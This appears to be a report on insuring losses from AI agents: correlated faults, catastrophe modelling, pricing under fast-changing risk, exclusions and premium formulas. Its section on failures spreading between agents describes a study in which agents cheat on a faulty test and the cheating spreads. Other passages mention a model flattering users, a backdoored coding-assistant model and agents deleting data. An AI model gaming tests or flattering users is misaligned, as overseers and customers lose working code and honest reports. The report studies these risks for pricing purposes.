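As N grows, the first term shrinks to zero and the second stays the same. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) give this result in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a study of how to price agent losses from logs. They conclude that even detailed pricing of each customer must be combined with coverage limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop.

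Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the yearly total averages $10 million, with a standard deviation of $3.1 million. A shared fault with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of costing half of the customers $1 million each adds only $0.5 million to that average. But in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes $500 million for it, plus about $5 million for ordinary losses among the other customers.

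| Customers | Standard deviation per customer, independent losses | Standard deviation per customer, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3,100 | $16,000 |
| 100,000 | $310 | $15,600 |
| 10 million | $31 | $15,600 |

Value at risk may not reflect the shared fault at all. If the fault has a 1 in 1,100 chance of occurring each year, the 99.9 percent value at risk is about $24 million, because years with the fault are slightly too rare to affect it. If the chance is 1 in 900, the value at risk is about $500 million. Nobody can estimate the frequency of such a fault that precisely. Expected shortfall is much steadier, rising only from about $460 million to $505 million for the same change in frequency.

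Holding capital for the bad year costs far more than the expected loss. If investors want 8 percent a year on $500 million, the insurer must earn them $40 million, or $40,000 per customer, while the expected loss is $10,500 per customer. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, argues that a premium that accounted for the worst correlated loss would be more than customers would plausibly pay. This is less clear for a large reinsurer, which can hold the same capital against hurricanes and earthquakes too.

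### Why a correlation coefficient misses the bad year

In this example, the correlation between any two customers' losses is 0.024, low enough that an analyst might reasonably treat the customers as independent.

A model can match the correlation between customers' losses and still understate large total losses. A common method, the Gaussian copula, draws a hidden score for each customer from a bell curve, correlates the scores, and records a loss when a score passes a threshold. If an analyst matches both the loss frequency and the correlation of 0.024, the model's once-in-1,000-years total is a little under $150 million. The shared fault produces $500 million with the same frequency and correlation.

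The difference lies in what happens at the extremes. Tail dependence is the chance that one quantity is extremely high when another is, in the limit as "extremely" becomes more and more demanding:

λ = limit, as p → 1, of P(X exceeds its p-quantile | Y exceeds its p-quantile)

If two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.5, then when one exceeds its once-in-20 level, the other does too 24 percent of the time. This falls to 13 percent at the once-in-100 level and 5 percent at the once-in-1,000 level. *Non-linear dependences in finance* (2013) notes that for every correlation below 1, the percentage approaches zero as the levels become more extreme. By contrast, if only a shared fault can cost a customer more than $1 million, whenever one customer has such a loss, about half of the others have one too, however rare the fault is.

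*Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) traces several common fallacies to the assumption that what is true of normal and similar distributions is true of other risks. One such mistake is to ignore correlations because they are small. Cooke, Kousky and Joe call these micro correlations and point out that the correlation between two totals grows as more risks are added to each. If two insurers each cover 500 of the customers above, the correlation between their annual totals is 0.92, so a reinsurer gets little diversification from covering both.

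The number of independent customers that would give the same variance is

N_effective = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two customers. For 1,000 customers and ρ = 0.024, this is about 41. For ten million customers it is about 42.

Even the small correlation does not show up in most records. An insurer that observes this portfolio for ten years has a 99 percent chance of seeing no fault year, in which case the losses will look independent.

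### Building the missing years from scenarios

Property insurers had the same difficulty with hurricanes, because a few decades of claims include too few severe storms. They now use catastrophe models, which combine scenarios with details of what each insurer covers. These models simulate tens or hundreds of thousands of plausible events. Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) stresses that they do not forecast the future.

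The modelling firm RMS starts with an event set, a database of scenarios, each with a size, a location or path, and a yearly rate. An exposure map records where the insured properties are, and a damage function converts the local strength of the event into a cost for each type of building. A financial module then applies deductibles and limits. According to Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the computer calculates the loss from every event to every policy in the portfolio. Sorting the losses by size and adding up the rates gives a loss curve, which shows how often the insurer should expect a loss of at least a given size.

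The table applies these steps to three invented events in a portfolio of 1,000 firms that use agents.

| Event | Average interval | Firms hit | Cost per firm | Total | Interval between events at least this costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-long outage at a model provider | 5 years | 600 | $20,000 | $12 million | 4.5 years |
| Coding agent update that deletes data | 50 years | 150 | $400,000 | $60 million | 45 years |
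| Malicious instruction that spreads between agents | 500 years | 500 | $1 million | $500 million | 500 years |

The outage accounts for just over half of the $4.6 million expected annual loss, while the capital depends almost entirely on the third row.

For AI agents, the financial module is the most complete part, because policies with deductibles and limits already exist. Work on the event set has begun. *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, 2026), a report from the cyber modelling firm CyberCube, describes six families of AI events, but each family needs many specific scenarios with rates before it can produce a loss curve. Cyber insurance went through this stage earlier. Carrier Management (2019) reported on a model from CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter that applied scenarios such as a long outage at a major cloud provider to an imaginary portfolio with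 $2.6 billion of premiums or coverage. Business interruption made up 92 percent of the insured cost in that scenario.

Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks what share of agents depends on the same model providers, cloud companies or tools. Product names are not a reliable guide to these shared dependencies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two models.

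The damage function may be the hardest part to build. Modellers can use past claims to check how much damage a given wind speed does to a wooden house, but they have no comparable claims for an hour of faulty agent behaviour at a hospital or a bank.

### One provider behind many agents

A single point of failure is a shared technology whose breakdown disrupts many companies at once. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80 percent of the market for business access to foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build agents on, so at least one of the three has more than a quarter of the market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60 percent of the cloud computing that agents run on. Market share is a rough measure of exposure, because a provider's customers may use its services for anything from drafting emails to moving money.

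Trout and colleagues give two examples of a single defect that reached a very large number of users. Researchers found a vulnerability in every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform that could have leaked sensitive customer records. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Neither case led to a catastrophic insured loss.

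The best evidence on cost comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that affected about 8.5 million Windows devices (Wells, 2024, *CrowdStrike event insured loss to fall between $300m & $1bn*). The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Healthcare companies lost the most, $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

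Estimates of the insured part varied widely:

| Source of estimate | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1 billion to $3 billion |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, although the outage had already happened and its cause was known. Anyone estimating losses from a future fault in an AI model would also have to guess how likely the fault was and who it would affect.

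Parametrix expected cyber policies to cover only 10 to 20 percent of Fortune 500 companies' losses from the CrowdStrike outage, leaving the companies to bear the rest, according to Artemis' *Parametrix estimates CrowdStrike insured losses at between $540m and $1.08bn*. One reason is that policies usually pay for interruptions only after a waiting period, which Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) puts at 4 to 12 hours. CyberCube thought the outage might cause the largest single insured loss in two decades of dedicated cyber insurance, but that the loss would still be far below the extreme scenarios that modellers use.

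Guy Carpenter's analysts have argued that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that worries catastrophe modellers. *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, the Casualty Actuarial Society's account of one of its 2025 meetings, reports that CyberCube and Cyence agreed because they thought too few companies depended on AI for much of their revenue. They expected AI to make existing attacks more frequent and more severe, for example by letting an attacker who managed 10 attacks a week carry out 100. One analyst said that a company using a hosted model loses access when the provider goes down, while one that downloads a model also brings any hidden bug or backdoor into its own systems.

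That was a reasonable reading of how companies used AI in 2025, but whether it still holds depends on how much work they hand over to agents. In 2026 CyberCube urged modellers to start including AI, because computing, cloud and model providers could become shared points of failure if AI turned into core infrastructure. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues judged accumulation risk from AI to be low for now, or manageable through exclusions, but expected this to change quickly. In November the broker Aon warned of systemic losses from failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). Three of Trout's co-authors work for Aon, so those two opinions are not independent.

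Backup arrangements reduce the danger, but mainly from outages. Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a second provider ready, and that each provider runs several model families that fail in different ways. Software can detect that a model has stopped responding and switch to the backup. A backup does little against a model that stays online and deletes the wrong files, because nothing triggers the switch until someone notices the damage. A leaked database also can't be made private again, whereas CrowdStrike's customers could restore their machines once they had the fix.

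Using several models also makes each shared loss smaller. In the earlier example, suppose the 500 customers who share one model split equally among five, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a fault. The expected cost of shared faults is still $0.5 million a year, but it now comes from a $100 million loss once in 200 years on average, instead of a $500 million loss once in 1,000 years. The whole benefit depends on the five models failing independently.

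### Different models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies learn from similar text and often go wrong in similar ways. Kim and colleagues compared answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time; random picks would have matched 33 percent of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after allowing for company and design, so better models may fail less often but be more likely to fail in the same way.

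The chance that two models both fail depends on their error rates, p1 and p2, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both fail) = p1 × p2 + ρ × √[p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)]

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to test whether pairing models from different families helps. The researchers had 15 open models judge claims, and they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

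Correlation matters much more when errors are rare. If two agents each fail on 1 percent of tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 percent of tasks. With a correlation of 0.26, both fail on 0.27 percent, about 27 times as many. Nobody knows whether correlations measured on fairly hard questions also apply to rare, costly mistakes.

Larger groups of models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3 percent, and a copula with tail dependence predicted 2.6 percent. Chen attributes the gap to a common cause that pairwise statistics cannot capture, like the shared fault in the insurance example. The evidence rests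 on only 17 problems, and wrong answer keys could account for a few of them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula for N_effective to nine models that grade text. Their errors have an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine carry about as much information as 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one item in the whole test.

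These studies suggest that a customer can't escape shared risk by choosing another provider. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a similar warning from research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen. But a shared weakness doesn't produce a catastrophic year by itself. If every model mishandles the same unusual type of database, and customers run into that database at random times, the insurer faces a higher but steady rate of losses that it can average out. Losses accumulate when something triggers the weakness everywhere at once, such as a change to a popular software library or a malicious instruction on a page that many agents read. Trout and colleagues list attacks that could work against all models, but say researchers have only demonstrated them and none has caused a major loss. They add that fast patching limits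 how long such a weakness lasts.

### Failures that spread between agents

Agents can also pass a failure to one another, even if few of them would have failed alone. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* with programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, so an agent could either report the fault or cheat by writing code just to pass, which the instructions forbade.

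Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. Over five rounds, each agent saw the code that six neighbours submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share that cheated reached only 12 percent.

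None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. In separate experiments with a shared record of teammates' work, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even after seeing a cheat that the record marked as accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. Cheating on a test does not directly cost anyone money, but code that passes its checks without working could go unnoticed and cause losses later.

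The key quantity for a loss model is R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If R is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. At R = 1, the chance that an outbreak exceeds n agents falls only in proportion to 1/√n, until n nears the number of agents the outbreak can reach. The number of losses then has a heavy tail, even if each loss is small. A warning that lowers R from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the average outbreak from 10 failures to 2, so measures that slow the spread may be worth more to an insurer than measures that prevent a few initial failures.

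An outbreak within one company's team of agents is a single large claim. It becomes accumulation risk when agents at different companies read each other's output. Failures have already spread through public material on a small scale. Trout and colleagues describe how users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot posted its "evil" replies online in 2023, and the chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made the "evil" persona easier to bring out again.

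### Event definitions, limits and exclusions

Insurers currently control these risks mainly through contracts. In the main example, lowering each policy's limit from $1 million to $250,000 cuts the loss in a fault year from about $505 million to $126 million. It also cuts the expected loss by three-quarters, so the loss in a fault year is still about 48 times the expected loss.

Aggregation clauses, which define when several losses count as one event, matter most in the insurer's own reinsurance. Suppose a fault in a shared model causes 500 losses of $1 million each, and a reinsurer has agreed to pay the part of any event's cost between $50 million and $500 million. The reinsurer pays $450 million if the losses count as one event, and nothing if they count as 500 events. Customers may discover the effects of a model fault over several months, so a clause that groups losses by the faulty model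 version would work better than one that groups them by timing, provided that investigators can identify the version.

Excluding failures of the upstream model lowers the insurer's costs. In the example, this removes only 5 percent of the expected loss but nearly all of the capital the insurer needs. Customers may accept the exclusion in return for a lower premium, since each has only a 1-in-2,000 chance of being harmed by the shared fault in a given year. But when the fault occurs, 500 companies are without cover at the same time, and some may be one another's suppliers and customers.

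The exclusion is also hard to apply when the cause of a loss is unclear, as it was in Anthropic's incidents. In such cases, the exclusion replaces uncertainty about the size of losses with disputes over who pays for them.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* found no public product that covers the combined losses across a portfolio when a foundation model fails. It considers alternatives including shared reinsurance pools, government backstops and catastrophe bonds, which pass extreme losses to investors. A bond needs a trigger that both sides can observe, such as a provider outage of a certain length. A bond with that trigger would pay out after a long outage that cost customers little, but would pay nothing if the model stayed online and deleted their data.

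## When the risk changes faster than losses are recorded

Most frequency and severity models assume that next year's losses will follow the same distribution as past losses. When that distribution changes over time, the loss process is non-stationary, and each year in a ten-year record reflects a different risk. For AI agents, the risk may change so quickly that even a two-year record needs correction before use.

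### Four moving parts

An insurer's expected loss in year t is roughly the product of four quantities:

expected insured loss = V(t) × r(t) × s(t) × q(t)

V is exposure, r is the number of events per unit of exposure, s is the average cost of an event to everyone it harms, and q is the share of that cost that the insured company must legally pay.

These quantities can move in opposite directions. According to Trout and colleagues, AI incidents roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025, while usage grew about 4.5-fold a year. Over the two years, usage (V) therefore rose about twentyfold and incidents about fourfold, so the rate per unit of use (r) fell to about a fifth. Suppose that over the same period the average cost of an incident also rose by half each year, and courts raised the share that companies pay from 20 to 40 percent. The expected insured loss would then be about 18 times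 as high, despite the fall in r.

Legal liability can change even if agents behave as before. Trout and colleagues point out that one court ruling can suddenly redefine the duty of care for a whole class of policyholders. A ruling can also raise the cost of past events covered by policies the insurer can no longer reprice. US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, 140 percent more than in 2024.

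### Two opposite errors from the same records

Suppose that at the end of 2026 an insurer uses claims from 2025 to set its prices for 2027. In 2025 its customers had 100 events in one billion tasks. If the growth rates above continue, they will have 400 events in about 20 billion tasks in 2027.

An analyst who uses the old count will forecast 100 events, which is too low by a factor of four. One who multiplies the old rate per task by the new number of tasks will forecast about 2,000, which is too high by a factor of five. If customers buy one-year policies throughout 2027 rather than all on 1 January, the average loss happens half a year later, and the two errors grow to factors of 5.7 and 7.6.

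### Recent data or enough data

One remedy is to give recent events more weight. The length of task that coding agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so an analyst might halve an event's weight for every four months of its age. An event from a year ago would count for 1/8, and one from two years ago for 1/64. However long the record, the weights add up to only 4/ln(2), or 5.8, months of events. At a steady 100 events a year, that is 48 events. The random error is about 10 percent, the same as for a plain average over the last 11.5 months. This is slightly lower than it would be for 48 equally weighted events, because older events still contribute a little.

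The next table applies different half-lives to a yearly count that doubles every year and has now reached 100.

| Half-life of the weights | Typical random error | Average estimate, as a share of the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 22% | 92% |
| 4 months | 13% | 75% |
| 1 year | 10% | 50% |
| 3 years | 9% | 25% |

With 100 events a year, a short half-life is clearly better. But for serious events that now happen only once a year, every random error in the table is ten times as large. With a four-month half-life, the typical error would be larger than the estimate.

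### Trend factors and changing rates

Actuaries often keep the older data and adjust them. A trend factor multiplies past losses by (1 + g)^t, where g is the yearly growth rate and t is the number of years between the midpoints of the data period and the period to be priced. Frequency and severity usually get separate factors. In the example above, the rate per task is multiplied by 0.44 each year, or by 0.20 over two years. Multiplying the forecast of 2,000 events by 0.20 gives 400, the correct number.

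That works only because the example assumes a known growth rate. For real AI systems, the estimated rate depends heavily on which data are used. Trout and colleagues found that public incidents per dollar of business spending on models fell by 91 percent in two years, a yearly factor of about 0.3. OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by 12 percent in a single year, a factor of 0.88. Over two years, forecasts based on these factors differ almost ninefold, and neither series measures losses caused by agents.

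A time-varying Poisson model estimates the trend from the events themselves. It lets the rate of events change as

λ(t) = V(t) × e^(a + bt)

where a sets the starting rate per unit of exposure and b sets its trend. The number of events in any period still follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean is λ(t) integrated over that period. The analyst chooses the a and b that make the observed dates most probable.

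With 30 events spread evenly over three years, the 95 percent interval for next year's expected count extends a factor of about 2.5 above and below the central estimate. For the third year ahead, the factor exceeds 5. With 300 events, next year's factor falls to 1.3, so this method suits common mishaps much better than rare, serious ones.

A smooth trend also misses sudden jumps, such as when a vendor replaces the AI model behind thousands of agents overnight. Statistical models that let the rate drift at random, like the one Peters, Shevchenko and Wüthrich built for banks, can adapt to a jump, but only after new losses arrive.

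### Costs arrive last

An insurer can count an event when the customer reports it, but learns the cost only when the claim settles. A claim for restoring a database might settle in weeks, while a lawsuit might take years.

Suppose that incidents double every year and claims take three years to settle on average, with exponentially distributed delays. Two-thirds of all incidents so far would still be unsettled, and the settled ones would have happened 2.4 years ago on average. If the average cost of an incident rose by half each year, the settled claims would average only 45 percent of the current cost. Incident counts would be up to date, but the severity data would come from an earlier generation of agents. Trout and colleagues estimate that developers take about eight months to build agents, deploy them and learn from their use, compared with about ten years for cars. They say useful claims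 data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices.

Losses also prompt repairs that make the record less representative of current risk. After the PocketOS incident, for example, Railway introduced a delay on deletions. If 60 of an insurer's 100 past events exploited a flaw that a vendor has since fixed, keeping all 100 in the data overstates that kind of loss. Removing the 60 is accurate only if the fix works and no new kind of failure takes their place.

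Rising premiums in the 1970s eventually led malpractice insurers and American anaesthesiologists to start the Closed Claims Project, which analyses confidential claims to find safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues report that experts credit the project with much of the improvement. The average payment per claim rose over the same period. An actuary who priced 1990s policies from 1970s claims would have expected about ten times as many deaths as occurred and underestimated the average payment.

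Experience can also make the risk worse. A company whose agent works well for six months may give it access to more systems, which would increase the possible loss.

### Can telemetry keep up?

Trout and colleagues argue that actuarial models on their own will always lag behind AI agents. They want insurers to test each customer's system repeatedly and to set prices using telemetry, the usage data that model providers already collect. Trout and two co-authors disclose that they work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose own standard requires quarterly tests.

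Frequent tests would reduce the lag. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every four months, it grows by 68 percent between quarterly tests and eightfold between annual questionnaires. But tests and telemetry track some of the four changing factors better than others.

| Moving part | What can update it quickly | What still lags |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Daily counts of tokens, tool calls and high-impact actions | Little, if providers share their data |
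| Rate per unit of exposure | Repeated tests, blocked requests, records of human approvals | Failures that nobody thought to test for |
| Severity | Records of what an agent can access and change | Repair costs, customers' losses, settlements |
| Legal liability | Almost nothing | Court rulings and new laws |

Exposure is the easiest part of a forecast to update, but updating it alone can make the forecast worse. The fivefold overestimate above came from combining current usage with an old rate. An insurer that buys a usage feed therefore also needs a fresh estimate of the rate.

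Telemetry can quickly reveal changes in how often common failures happen. If an insurer's rate rose suddenly from 100 events a year to 200, its monthly count would go from about 8 to about 17, and the change would be obvious within two months. But if losses above $10 million went from once in 40 years to once in 20, ten years of perfect logs would probably contain no losses that large.

The claim that actuarial models must lag is therefore too strong for exposure and common failures, but largely right for severity and legal liability. Pricing with little data can still work. Nuclear insurers once estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found this to be the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period had put it at once in 20,000 reactor-years. But nuclear plants change far more slowly than AI agents, so the insurers'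 estimate could stay useful for decades.

### Ransomware

Cyber insurers have already faced a risk that changed faster than their prices. Ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's data until the victim pays, surged in 2020 and 2021. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could have reduced the surge by requiring basic protections, such as a second login step, earlier, but competition for customers had weakened their bargaining power.

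The loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurers, the gap between the quarter of companies with the lowest loss ratios and the quarter with the highest widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Premiums then rose abruptly and the gap narrowed.

Trout and colleagues take the wider gap as a sign that careful insurers had fewer and smaller claims. The gap is weak evidence of this, because sorting insurers by their results produces a gap even if they differ only in luck. If every insurer's loss ratio had risen by 40 percent, the gap would have widened by exactly as much as it did. A survey of German businesses is more persuasive. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70 percent at insured firms, compared with 250 percent across the economy, but firms that buy insurance may simply have been more careful.

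### Terrorism after September 2001

Before September 2001, standard commercial policies in the US covered terrorism (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). The insured buildings were almost the same on 12 September as on 10 September, but insurers' estimates of the frequency and size of attacks had changed completely.

Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks caused about $150 billion in losses in 2026 dollars, including lost economic output. Direct losses were $14 billion for lives and $42 billion for property, together a little over a third of the total. Property premiums rose by only about 5 percent, but many insurers added terrorism exclusions. Borrowers could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, which halted large construction projects, and airlines grounded aircraft until the government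 stepped in. The average premium was a poor measure of the change in the market because insurers had stopped selling much of the cover.

After the ransomware surge, insurers could use the new claims to set new prices, but after the September 2001 attacks they had one enormous event and no reliable way to estimate when the next would happen.

### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put a probability on an outcome, from uncertainty, where they can't. The reinsurer Gen Re illustrated the difference in August 2026 with two urns. One holds 19 blue marbles and one amber, so the chance of drawing amber is 1 in 20, which is enough to work out a fair bet. The other holds 20 marbles in an unknown mix of the two colours, so the chance could be anything from 0 to 1.

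Gen Re then considered a hypothetical insurer with 10,000 cyber policies. Each policy costs $15,000 a year and pays up to $2 million, so the insurer collects $150 million in annual premiums. About 2 percent of customers have an ordinary incident each year, and the average incident costs $250,000. That gives 200 claims and an expected loss of $50 million, which the insurer can estimate from its own records.

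Suppose 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker corrupts its underlying model so that the assistant recommends code with a hidden backdoor. No insurer has a record of such an event. Gen Re argues that its probability is impossible to estimate, but that the insurer can still calculate the most it would pay, which is 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion.

The policy wording can lower that maximum. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for losses from a shared software source, the event costs the insurer no more than $400 million, or 267 percent of its yearly premiums. Adding $50 million of ordinary claims brings the total to 300 percent. Reinsurers that take a fixed share of a cyber insurer's premiums and losses often cap what they pay at around that level. The $100,000 limit applies to each event, so two such events in a year could cost $800 million. The calculation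 also depends on knowing which customers share a supplier. If all 10,000 turned out to depend on the same one, the maximum would be $1 billion.

An insurer that knows its maximum loss can work out how rare that loss must be for a given premium to cover it. If the insurer adds 10 percent to every premium for this event, it collects another $15 million a year. With the $100,000 limit, it breaks even if the worst case happens once in 27 years, and without the limit, only if it happens about once in 530 years. An underwriter can judge whether either interval seems plausible, even if nobody can measure the true one.

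A risk that was once measurable can also become uncertain. If the share of customers with ordinary incidents rose from 2 to 4 percent and the average claim doubled, the expected loss would be $200 million, more than the insurer's premium income. Ransomware losses surged in this way, although insurers had thought they could estimate them from their records.

### Shorter policies and lower limits

An insurer can sell shorter policies so that it can update its prices more often. If the rate of incidents doubles steadily over a year, a one-year policy priced at the starting rate will have 44 percent more incidents than the price assumes. For a three-month policy, the excess is only 9 percent. Shorter policies don't solve the problem of lawsuits that arrive long after an incident, but insurers can address it with "claims-made" policies, which cover only claims that arrive during the policy term.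 Customers then need to keep renewing to stay covered for old mistakes, possibly at much higher prices.

Insurers can use policy limits to reduce their exposure to the least certain losses, and charge a higher premium for the uncertainty they still accept. Trout and colleagues report that specialist AI policies offered up to $50 million of cover in 2026, roughly a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest deployments will need.

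### Exclusions in late 2026

For years, most AI losses fell under policies that did not mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with "silent cyber", in which ordinary policies covered hacking losses that insurers had not priced. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* dates the concern about silent cyber to the NotPetya attack of 2017. By 2020 the Lloyd's insurance market required clear wording in its property reinsurance treaties.

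Insurance coverage for AI is changing quickly. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard US policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

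ISO's definition covers any trained system that can create content or responses, including code. It seems to apply to agents as well as simple chatbots, although Trout and colleagues consider the risks of the two materially different. General liability policies usually don't treat data as property, so these exclusions probably matter less for a deleted database than for an agent that defames somebody or controls machinery.

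US regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed, according to Trout and colleagues. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) noted that by November these clauses were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. But RAND's September study found that most insurers' forms still did not mention AI.

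Cyber insurers have been more willing to keep the risk. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that they were mostly clarifying existing wording rather than adding exclusions. QBE said its cyber policies still cover conventional cyber incidents caused by AI, and Beazley was developing new cover. Coverage is harder to determine when an agent causes harm using access that a company gave it on purpose, because most cyber policies require a security event such as a break-in. Some executives were also discussing exclusions for cases where one model's failure affects many companies, and for costly decisions by an agent that works as designed.

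The two trends help explain why accounts of the market differ. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, said in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) that insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* found that some British insurers were adding explicit AI cover while American insurers concentrated on exclusions.

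Executives at the insurance broker Marsh oppose broad AI exclusions. One of them argues in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) that insurers will find it impossible to separate AI from the other causes of many losses. Marsh earns money from arranging cover, but its objection is reasonable, because an exclusion for losses "arising out of" AI could affect almost any claim once most office work involves AI. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, also said there had been very few claims so far, so the exclusions mostly reflect fear of future losses.

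An insurer that excludes agent losses also receives no claims from which to estimate their frequency or cost, so it has no better basis for pricing them a few years later. Trout and colleagues describe such exclusions as a market exit without a clear way back.

### Public backstops

When private insurers withdraw, governments can take on the largest losses. The US has done this for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers pay about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays up to about $13 billion more, and the government covers the next layer. Trout and colleagues report that the scheme has earned the government a modest net profit. By contrast, they call the federal terrorism insurance programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged companies to take more risk.

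For AI, they expect private markets to offer limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion, and almost none above that. A government guarantee could keep insurers in the market after a disaster, and the government could demand safety measures in return. But the government would have to price the guarantee with no better loss records than insurers have.

The terrorism programme is still temporary after more than two decades. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* that both houses of Congress had passed seven-year extensions by late September 2026, but with different thresholds. Snape (2026) warns in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop* that cyberterrorism could leave companies exposed even with the programme in place. An accidental fault in an AI model would not qualify, because the programme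 pays only for acts that the government certifies as terrorism.

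## Published attempts to price AI agent losses

Several papers from 2026 try to price AI agent losses without waiting for claims data. The most detailed is by Xu and colleagues, who argue that an insurer should price each piece of work an agent does instead of the model it runs on. They call this unit an episode, made up of one customer, one task and the trace of the agent's actions. The same model might tidy a test folder for one customer and change live payment records for another, so a single premium for the product would overcharge the first and undercharge the second.

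### From recorded actions to a premium

The method gives every action in a trace five scores:

- Irreversibility (I) runs from 0 for reading a file to 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion.
- Blast radius (B) rises with the number of files, records or services that the action affects.
- Uncertainty (U) is high if the agent might easily have done something else.
- Timing (T) depends on when in the task the action happens.
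- Attribution (A) is high if the logs would clearly show that the agent caused a loss.

The risk score of the action is

r = I × [w1 × logistic(B) + w2 × U + w3 × T + w4 × A]

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. For coding tasks the four weights are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.25. Because I multiplies everything else, an action that changes nothing scores zero.

The score for the whole trace, R, is 60 percent of the average action score plus 40 percent of the average over the highest-scoring fifth of actions. The chance of a claim is then

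p = logistic(6R − 3)

and the expected claim is

p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(X − D, 0), C)]

Here X is the cost of a failure, D the deductible, C the limit, ρ the share that the customer keeps, and v the average attribution score. The premium adds a charge for bad outcomes:

premium = 1.05 × expected claim + λ × expected shortfall at 95% + $50

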